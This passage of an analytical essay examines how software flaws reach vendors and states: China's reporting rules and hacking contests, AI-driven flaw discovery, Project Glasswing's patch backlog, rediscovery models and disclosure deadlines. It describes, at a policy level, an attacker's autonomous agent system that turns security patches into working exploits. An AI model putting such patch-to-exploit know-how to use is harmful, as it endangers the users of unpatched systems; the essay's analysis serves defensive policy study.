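Tencent doesn't mention telling the Chinese authorities. It doesn't make OpenClaw or Linux, so on a narrow reading of the 2021 rules it was only encouraged to tell them, although it runs Linux on its own servers. But Tencent is one of the 29 companies in the top tier of suppliers to the Ministry of State Security's flaw database, and one lab's 33 flaws would almost fill the yearly quota of 35. There is no sign that Tencent used them to meet the quota, though the projects' thank-you notes wouldn't show it if it had. Benincasa describes Tencent's relations with the state as more strained than Qihoo 360's.

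GEEKCON is China's closest equivalent to an independent Pwn2Own. DarkNavy, the successor to Keen Team, which broke into an iPhone in Tokyo in 2013, founded it as GeekPwn in 2014. It has held events in several Chinese cities and in Las Vegas, and planned its 2025 events for Dubai and Shanghai. According to GEEKCON, one entry by Yunfan Zhan of DarkNavy used previously unknown flaws to take over several cryptocurrency hardware wallets, which store the keys to their owners' money, and make transfers from them.

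Pwn2Own's published rules cover the handover of flaws to manufacturers, but it is unclear whether GEEKCON requires contestants to tell them, or how soon. The 2021 rules allowed Zhan to tell a foreign wallet maker and to show the hack on stage without explaining it, so the makers could have heard that day, months earlier or never. A notice from a wallet maker crediting Zhan would at least prove that the maker heard.

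### Researchers and operators

Benincasa divides China's hackers into two groups. Elite researchers like Chen and Guang Gong win contests and receive rewards and credit from American vendors. There is usually no clear evidence that they take part in state hacking. The second group, contracted operators, breaks into foreign networks for Chinese agencies and generally doesn't enter contests or report flaws to vendors. The public knows of these operators from American indictments, the leaked files of the contractor i-SOON, and Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group that has exposed more than 30 people.

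If that is right, somebody has to pass the flaws from the researchers to the operators. In Benincasa's reading of the i-SOON files, security agencies collect the flaws found by Tianfu Cup contestants and send them to their provincial branches, which pass them to contractors. The researchers may not know this is happening. A Chinese researcher can therefore be an honest and generous source for Microsoft while the same flaw reaches people who attack Microsoft's customers.

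A researcher's own views may not decide what happens to a flaw, because the researcher's employer can submit it to the ministry under its quota without asking. Some researchers have told Lawfare that they want to improve global security and aren't driven by nationalism. Qidan He lost his job as head of security at the online retailer Pinduoduo after refusing to do what he described as illegal hacking. Pinduoduo had about 100 engineers and managers looking for Android flaws so it could spy on shoppers and competitors, but Benincasa found no sign that regulators punished it.

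The division between contest hackers and operators is not clear-cut. Operators may stay away from contests because they are less skilled, but Benincasa calls the evidence for that "rather thin", and a skilled spy has obvious reasons not to compete in public. The groups also have direct contacts. i-SOON organised its own hacking contest to attract talent, working with the Pangu Team, which is known for breaking into iPhones. In 2025 Benincasa described the same team as a member of i-SOON's "exploit-sharing network". According to a commentary from the London think tank RUSI, many of China's security start-ups and corporate security teams trace back to an earlier generation of patriotic hackers, and private companies increasingly carry out the state's operations. Where such ties exist, a flaw could pass from one firm to another without going through a ministry.

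### When the vendor and the state both know

Benincasa concludes that Chinese researchers probably report the flaws they find both to the government and to Western vendors. Alibaba Cloud's suspension over Log4j shows the risk of telling only the developers. Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud wrote privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, on 24 November 2021, and by 9 December had warned it that other people were discussing the flaw. Scott and colleagues regard Chen's handling of the flaw as close to best practice. An unnamed source told them that the ministry had probably based the six-month suspension on a clause in Alibaba's contract, not on the 2021 rules. Either way, a Chinese company could help the developers and avoid a suspension like Alibaba's by promptly telling both them and the government.

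So the number of flaws that reach Western vendors is a poor guide to what the Chinese state can do with them in the meantime. Suppose again that a researcher in Shanghai finds the missing length check in Clipsoft's program by 1 April, and that Clipsoft always needs 70 days to produce a patch.

| What happens | Clipsoft hears | The Chinese state hears | Patch | State's head start on the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
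| She tells Clipsoft, which has no business in China | 1 April | With everyone else | 10 June | None |
| She tells Clipsoft, which reports to the industry ministry | 1 April | 3 April | 10 June | 68 days |
| Her employer tells the Ministry of State Security and Clipsoft on the same day | 1 April | 1 April | 10 June | 70 days |
| Her employer tells the Ministry of State Security first and Clipsoft a month later | 1 May | 1 April | 10 July | 100 days |

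In all four cases, Clipsoft would thank the same researcher and a count like Benincasa's would include one Chinese credit. But in the last case, the state has 32 more days than under the reporting duty alone, and every user waits a month longer for the patch.

A company's filing with the industry ministry describes the flaw, but somebody still has to build an exploit from it, which can take much of the 68 days. A contest winner has already built one, so if the police keep a copy of what they see at the Tianfu Cup, they can use the exploit from the first day of their head start.

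None of this proves that state hackers use the time. In its introduction to an interview with Dakota Cary, The Record states as fact that China shares reported flaws with its hackers, who then exploit them, but Cary and Del Rosso's evidence shows only that an intelligence office can receive the reports.

Public records would allow a better test. Researchers could take all the flaws that Microsoft, Apple and Google credit to Chinese finders, count how many of them Chinese state hackers were using before the patch, and do the same for flaws credited to finders elsewhere. A clearly higher rate for the Chinese finders' flaws would suggest that the early reports lead to attacks. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It would miss undetected attacks, and it could not distinguish flaws that state hackers found themselves from flaws they received from a ministry. Microsoft's notice for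 the Office flaw would count against a link between the reports and attacks, since the company had seen no attacks by the day of the patch.

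## What AI discovery does to each route

The Office flaw that 360 attributes to its AI system is one of more than 67,000 flaws added to the CVE catalogue between January and late September 2026. The total for the year may reach 96,000, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Vendors, independent researchers and attackers all now use language models to look for flaws in code. The contest rules, company policies and laws that determine who is told about a flaw were written when flaws were harder to find.

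### Twice as many flaws, but not twice as many attacks

Grunewald, Mazumdar and Vanderlee, in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, compared published flaws with observed attacks for Google's threat intelligence group. The number of flaws published each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Part of the rise comes from automatic numbering. The Linux kernel accounted for about 5,000 of the CVE numbers that Google examined, and Google saw no zero-day attacks on them, according to IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026).

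The totals from single vendors are harder to dismiss. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, up from 309 a year earlier. An update to Google Chrome fixed 433, up from 11 in the equivalent 2025 update, and Google's staff found 401 of the 433, according to The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts only the flaws of 21 large organisations to keep out poor submissions, and it thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the rise.

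The figures for attacks depend on who is counting.

| Who counts | What they count | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Flaws that attackers used, per month | 10.5 (2025) | 18 (January to August) |
| Google | Zero-days among them, per month | 8 (2025) | 11 (January to August) |
| VulnCheck, a security company | Flaws with new evidence of attacks, per half-year | About 450 (second half of 2025) | 495 (first half) |
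| US government | Flaws on its official list of exploited vulnerabilities | | No rise by late July |

Google's monthly averages come from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), and the VulnCheck figures come from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The government's flat count is the weakest evidence of the three. VulnCheck runs decoy machines with real flaws and saw attackers use 61 of the newly exploited flaws against them, but only 12 of these were on the government's list. VulnCheck's own list is more inclusive. A third of its entries are flaws in website software such as WordPress plug-ins, and Google's smaller total probably excludes most of these.

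On every list, attacks grew more slowly than the number of published flaws. Google saw attackers use about one in 431 of the flaws published in 2026. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4%.

VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. So there's no sign yet that attackers are more likely to use flaws found with AI, although 14 is a small number and they may still use others. Google found that AI's discoveries tend to be more serious. Half of those it could identify let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at critical software.

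Attackers also seem to be getting faster. VulnCheck's median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days to 80. An adviser at Recorded Future told The Business Times that the average had fallen from 72 hours to 24. The two figures can't be measures of the same thing, and no method was given for the second. VulnCheck found no increase in attacks during the first month, with roughly 200 flaws used within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025.

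Google attributes most of the growth in attacks to n-days, and its figures narrowly support this. Its monthly average of exploited flaws rose by 7.5, with zero-days accounting for three of that increase and n-days for the other 4.5. The zero-day average was raised considerably by August, when there were 22. Without that month it would be about nine, close to the 2025 level, so September's figures will matter more than usual.

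### Project Glasswing and its backlog

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest organised attempt to get flaws fixed first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from a survey of some partners and doesn't show how many flaws they fixed.

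Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what became of the results.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

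Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside review, so some are probably false alarms. Maintainers have patched 12% of the total, twice the share in June. Anthropic counted 421 patches in September, so maintainers have added 208 in about two months. At that rate, the remaining 4,458 would still take more than three years, even with no new reports.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 2026 attributes slow patching to a shortage of people to check, report and repair flaws. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow its reporting. Companies using Anthropic's scanning product on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Companies can assign engineers to fix their own code, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers who handle outside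 reports in their spare time.

Outsiders have found other reasons to doubt the headline numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic does publish a ledger with a fingerprint of each finding, a code computed from its details, so that anyone can later check a published report against it. But only 217 findings in the ledger are labeled "fixed", according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Nobody has fully explained the gap between that number and 629.

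Patrick Garrity's earlier analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service after deciding they did not describe vulnerabilities. So part of the backlog consists of reports that need no action, but a maintainer still has to read them to find that out.

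### How long a flaw stays secret

The more people search, the more likely it is that two of them find the same flaw. In a simple model, one party keeps a flaw secret while others find it at a constant rate of *r* per year. The chance that nobody else has found it after *t* years is then e^(−*rt*), where e is about 2.718.

The usual starting point is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the American research institute RAND. They estimated that outsiders discover and disclose 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days within a year, which gives *r* = 0.0587 because e^(−0.0587) is 0.943. Another 2017 study, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, arrived at 15% to 20% using flaws in heavily examined products such as Chrome and Android. Neither study counts people who found a flaw and kept quiet.

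Nobody has measured the rate since AI tools became good at this work. Ten times RAND's rate is an assumption for illustration.

| Time since the first discovery | Chance that somebody else has found it, at RAND's rate | At ten times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 13.5% |
| 120 days | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| 1 year | 5.7% | 44% |
| 2 years | 11% | 69% |

An exploit that depends on several flaws is more fragile. DEVCORE's attack on Edge used four. At the tenfold rate, if discoveries are independent, the chance that someone else finds at least one of them within 90 days is 1 − e^(−4 × 0.587 × 90/365), or 44%.

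Some evidence suggests that the rate of rediscovery has risen, but it doesn't show by how much. Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity counted 18 findings in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic told the maintainers. That is 9% of the 202 findings then marked as fixed, or less than 1% of the roughly 2,300 that Anthropic had reported by then. Neither figure is a yearly rate, because the findings had waited different lengths of time to be reported. The 18 may also include flaws that a developer removed by accident while tidying the code.

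A researcher could get a better estimate from the ledger, which gives a date for each finding. Anthropic reveals the details later, so the researcher could then check when anyone else reported the same flaw. But the estimate would rely on dates from Anthropic's own records, which can be earlier than the fingerprint's first appearance online.

A constant rate also fits some products poorly. Hundreds of people are running the same few models over curl and the Linux kernel, which explains the duplicate reports that Linus Torvalds complained about. The firmware of an obscure heating controller may get no such attention, and a flaw in it could stay secret for decades.

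### Stockpiles, deadlines and patches

An agency that hoards flaws has the most to lose from AI discovery. At RAND's rate, others would have found about six in every hundred withheld flaws by the American equities board's first yearly review, and 44 at ten times that rate. The agency needs a much stronger argument for keeping a flaw if there is nearly an even chance that a rival will have it before the decision is reviewed.

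Brokers would adjust their prices. If every rediscovery leads to a fix, the $1.5 million deal paid in quarterly instalments is worth about $1.47 million at RAND's rediscovery rate and $1.22 million at ten times that rate. Sellers will probably want more money up front, and buyers will want to use the flaws sooner.

Hoarders can also lose flaws that nobody has rediscovered. Anthropic has been looking for code that programs expose to strangers unnecessarily. OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to distant servers, could run 4,500 lines of experimental code before checking whether the server had that feature switched on. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that after Anthropic shared its findings, OpenSSH's developers put about 20% of the code out of reach of anyone who hasn't logged in. That made any secret flaw in that part of the program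 much less useful to whoever held it.

However, an agency with a strong model can replace the flaws it loses. It can no longer count on a flaw working for seven years, so its advantage would come to depend on how fast it can find new ones, which requires computing power and access to the best models.

The same problem is milder for flaws on their way to a vendor. ZDI received 98 zero-days in Ireland in October 2026. The model predicts that over ZDI's written limit of 120 days, others will find about two of them at RAND's rate and 17 at ten times that rate. Many of those finders will report the flaw to the same vendor rather than attack with it. But each extra finder weakens ZDI's argument that secrecy protects people who don't buy its filters.

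For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws after 30 days, down from 90, and all others after 45, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Vendors can negotiate longer deadlines for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet standards. Anthropic explained the change by saying its old policy had assumed that "independent rediscovery of the same bug was unlikely".

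Whether a shorter deadline helps depends on whether the vendor can meet it. Suppose Clipsoft gets Anthropic's report on 1 April and needs until 10 June to produce a patch. At the tenfold rate, there is an 11% chance that somebody else will have found the flaw by then. With a 30-day limit, Anthropic publishes the flaw on 1 May, so it is public for 40 days before there is a patch. If the limit makes Clipsoft finish by 1 May, the chance of rediscovery falls to 5% and its customers are better off. Anthropic promises to attach a patch or a workaround where it can, which makes the better outcome more likely. But it admits that maintainers will be under more pressure, and it still hasn't published some serious reports that are past the 90-day limit.

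A shorter deadline would also reduce the head start that Chinese law gives the state. In Clipsoft's case, the industry ministry's lead over the public would shrink from 68 days to 28 if the flaw became public on 1 May. Rediscovery alone would hardly affect this route, because even at the tenfold rate there is about a 90% chance that no outsider finds the flaw within 68 days, and the ministry keeps receiving new filings.

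Once a patch is out, attackers can use AI to work out the flaw it fixes and write an exploit. In November, Google described a server that an attacker had left exposed, running a system of AI agents called exploit_agent. The system compared code from before and after security patches, identified the flaw, wrote an exploit and could launch it without human help. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, according to Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026). Google called it the first attack of its kind that it had observed.

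Attackers don't need a system that elaborate to move quickly. Hacktron, an AI research agent, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let strangers run commands on a server. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of publication and five more within a week. Although the AI was working for the defenders and the vendor had been warned, customers who took a week to update did so after the attacks had begun. Hospitals take an average of 491 days to update, so it hardly matters for them who learned of the flaw first.

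### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported them after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The researchers told the developers first, as coordinated disclosure requires.

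Then news of the flaw got out before the fixes were released. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that many people feared attackers with AI tools would move faster than website owners, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. AI has made this kind of rumour more useful to attackers. PHP's source code is public, so anyone who hears that it contains a critical flaw can have a model search for it, without waiting for a patch to compare with the old code.

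By 26 October, five days after the fix, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. Nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Attackers therefore had a working method within days, as they did with BeyondTrust, but it is less clear why the attacks didn't spread. Website owners may have updated unusually quickly because of the publicity, the decoys may have had settings rare on real sites, or the attackers may have picked a few targets and stayed quiet.

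The same two flaws would have reached different people by other routes.

| If the finder had | Those who could have known before the patch |
|---|---|
| Told the PHP developers, as happened | The finders, the developers and whoever heard the leak |
| Won with the flaws at Pwn2Own | Trend Micro as well, whose customers would have had filters |
| Worked for a Chinese company with a quota to fill | Possibly the Ministry of State Security as well |
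| Worked for an American agency | The officials on the equities board, who would have had a strong case for disclosure with 70% of websites at risk |
| Sold them to a broker | The broker and its customers, but probably not the PHP developers |

Rediscovery probably mattered little here. Even at the tenfold rate, and assuming that PHP's developers had the reports for three weeks, the chance that someone else independently found either flaw in that time is about 7%. The leak was the greater danger, and the early SharePoint attacks may also have come from a leak among people who had a legitimate reason to know. Telling fewer people early may therefore do more for users than shortening the deadline, at least when the vendor is quick.

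### Which side gains

Benincasa thinks mandatory reporting gives China an advantage, and AI could enlarge it. Microsoft disclosed 642 flaws in July 2026. A vendor with that many flaws would file about 20 reports a day if it applied China's two-day rule to all of them. The number of foreign vendors that file reports isn't public.

But AI also makes the reports less necessary. A state can run a model over open-source code itself, without a report from the maintainers. The reporting duty is still useful for closed products, because the vendor's engineers can search source code that outsiders never see. If attackers use about one in 431 published flaws, a ministry with thousands of reports also has to guess which flaws are worth writing exploits for, though it can use models for that too.

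Benincasa would be right if Chinese state groups used zero-days in closed products more often when the maker files with the ministry than when it doesn't. Testing this requires a list of the companies that file, which may be possible to compile because Cary and Del Rosso obtained partial membership lists. A general rise in Chinese zero-day attacks wouldn't be enough evidence, because hackers using better AI models could also cause one.

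Zhou Hongyi of 360 makes a different argument for Chinese flaw-finding, based on deterrence. He has compared Anthropic's Mythos to a nuclear weapon and presents 360's own platform, Tulongfeng, as the answer to it. 360 says Tulongfeng has found 3,432 flaws. The Chinese state has confirmed 105 of them, or 3%. The rest may be waiting for someone to check them, as most of Claude's candidates are. The confirmed count is the stronger evidence, but it comes from a government with an interest in the platform's reputation.

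Software flaws make poor deterrents. A country can show that it has missiles without using them up, but showing a flaw lets the other side repair it. Zhou's comparison works better for the tool that finds flaws, since a government can demonstrate that it finds them quickly while keeping its current ones secret. A win at a police-run contest might demonstrate this, and 360's claims from the Tianfu Cup are a similar advertisement. But even a credible threat has to stop something to be a deterrent. Espionage continues between countries that could easily hurt each other, and neither the SharePoint attackers nor the American agencies seem to have been deterred.

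Supporting Zhou's claim would take an independent trial of Tulongfeng and Mythos on the same code, which is feasible. It would also take some sign that American officials had held back an operation because of Tulongfeng, but any such evidence would be secret for decades.

AI discovery could favor defenders, who can get the strongest models early and patch many flaws at once. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. VulnCheck thinks this early access is, for now, more likely to help defenders than attackers, and Childs told The Business Times that he wasn't "seeing the numbers to back up the doom and gloom prophets". In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's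 security business, expects AI to eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, but warns of "a critical window of risk" first.

Much of this depends on whether a program contains few enough flaws to run out. If it does, every fix leaves attackers with fewer flaws to use, including those who already knew of the flaw in secret. Mozilla's result is consistent with either possibility. It removed 271 flaws, but it also showed that a search with a good model had missed most of what a better one could find a few weeks later. Mythos may likewise have missed most of what the next model could find. Stronger evidence that defenders are gaining would be a second or third scan that finds clearly fewer serious flaws even with a stronger model, or a fall in zero-day attacks on products with early access that other products don't share. Low attack totals so far are weaker evidence, because attackers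 may not yet have equivalent models and often first exploit a flaw months after its publication.

Anthropic chooses which members get early access. For the least restricted tier of its programme, which covers systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, it vets them together with the US government. This gives the government a say in who can defend their systems first, though the published terms don't entitle it to a copy of what members find. A Chinese bank or hospital is unlikely to be among the first to get access.

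The last position is that finding flaws no longer matters much, because security is now limited by how fast they can be repaired. Anthropic's funnel is the best evidence for this, and the company's critics mostly agree with the conclusion even when they dispute the numbers. If this is right, a new finder adds little to security, and a contest that brings in twice as many flaws may only lengthen the queue for repair. Pwn2Own ran out of stage time in Berlin, but its vendors' engineers are in even shorter supply. The DARPA systems, which anyone can now run, would help mainly by producing patches, and people would still have to read those.

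There are signs that the limit can move. Large vendors shipped record updates in July, and companies with their own engineers worked through Anthropic's findings far faster than volunteers did. So the claim probably applies more to open-source projects with few paid staff, and to organisations that install patches late, than to Microsoft or Google. Anthropic's new deadline will test whether the limit can move. If maintainers patch a much larger share of the flaws it reports after 1 January 2027 within 30 days, they were able to work faster but needed pressure to do so. If the share stays near 12%, Anthropic will be publishing serious unpatched flaws that attackers won't have to find for themselves.
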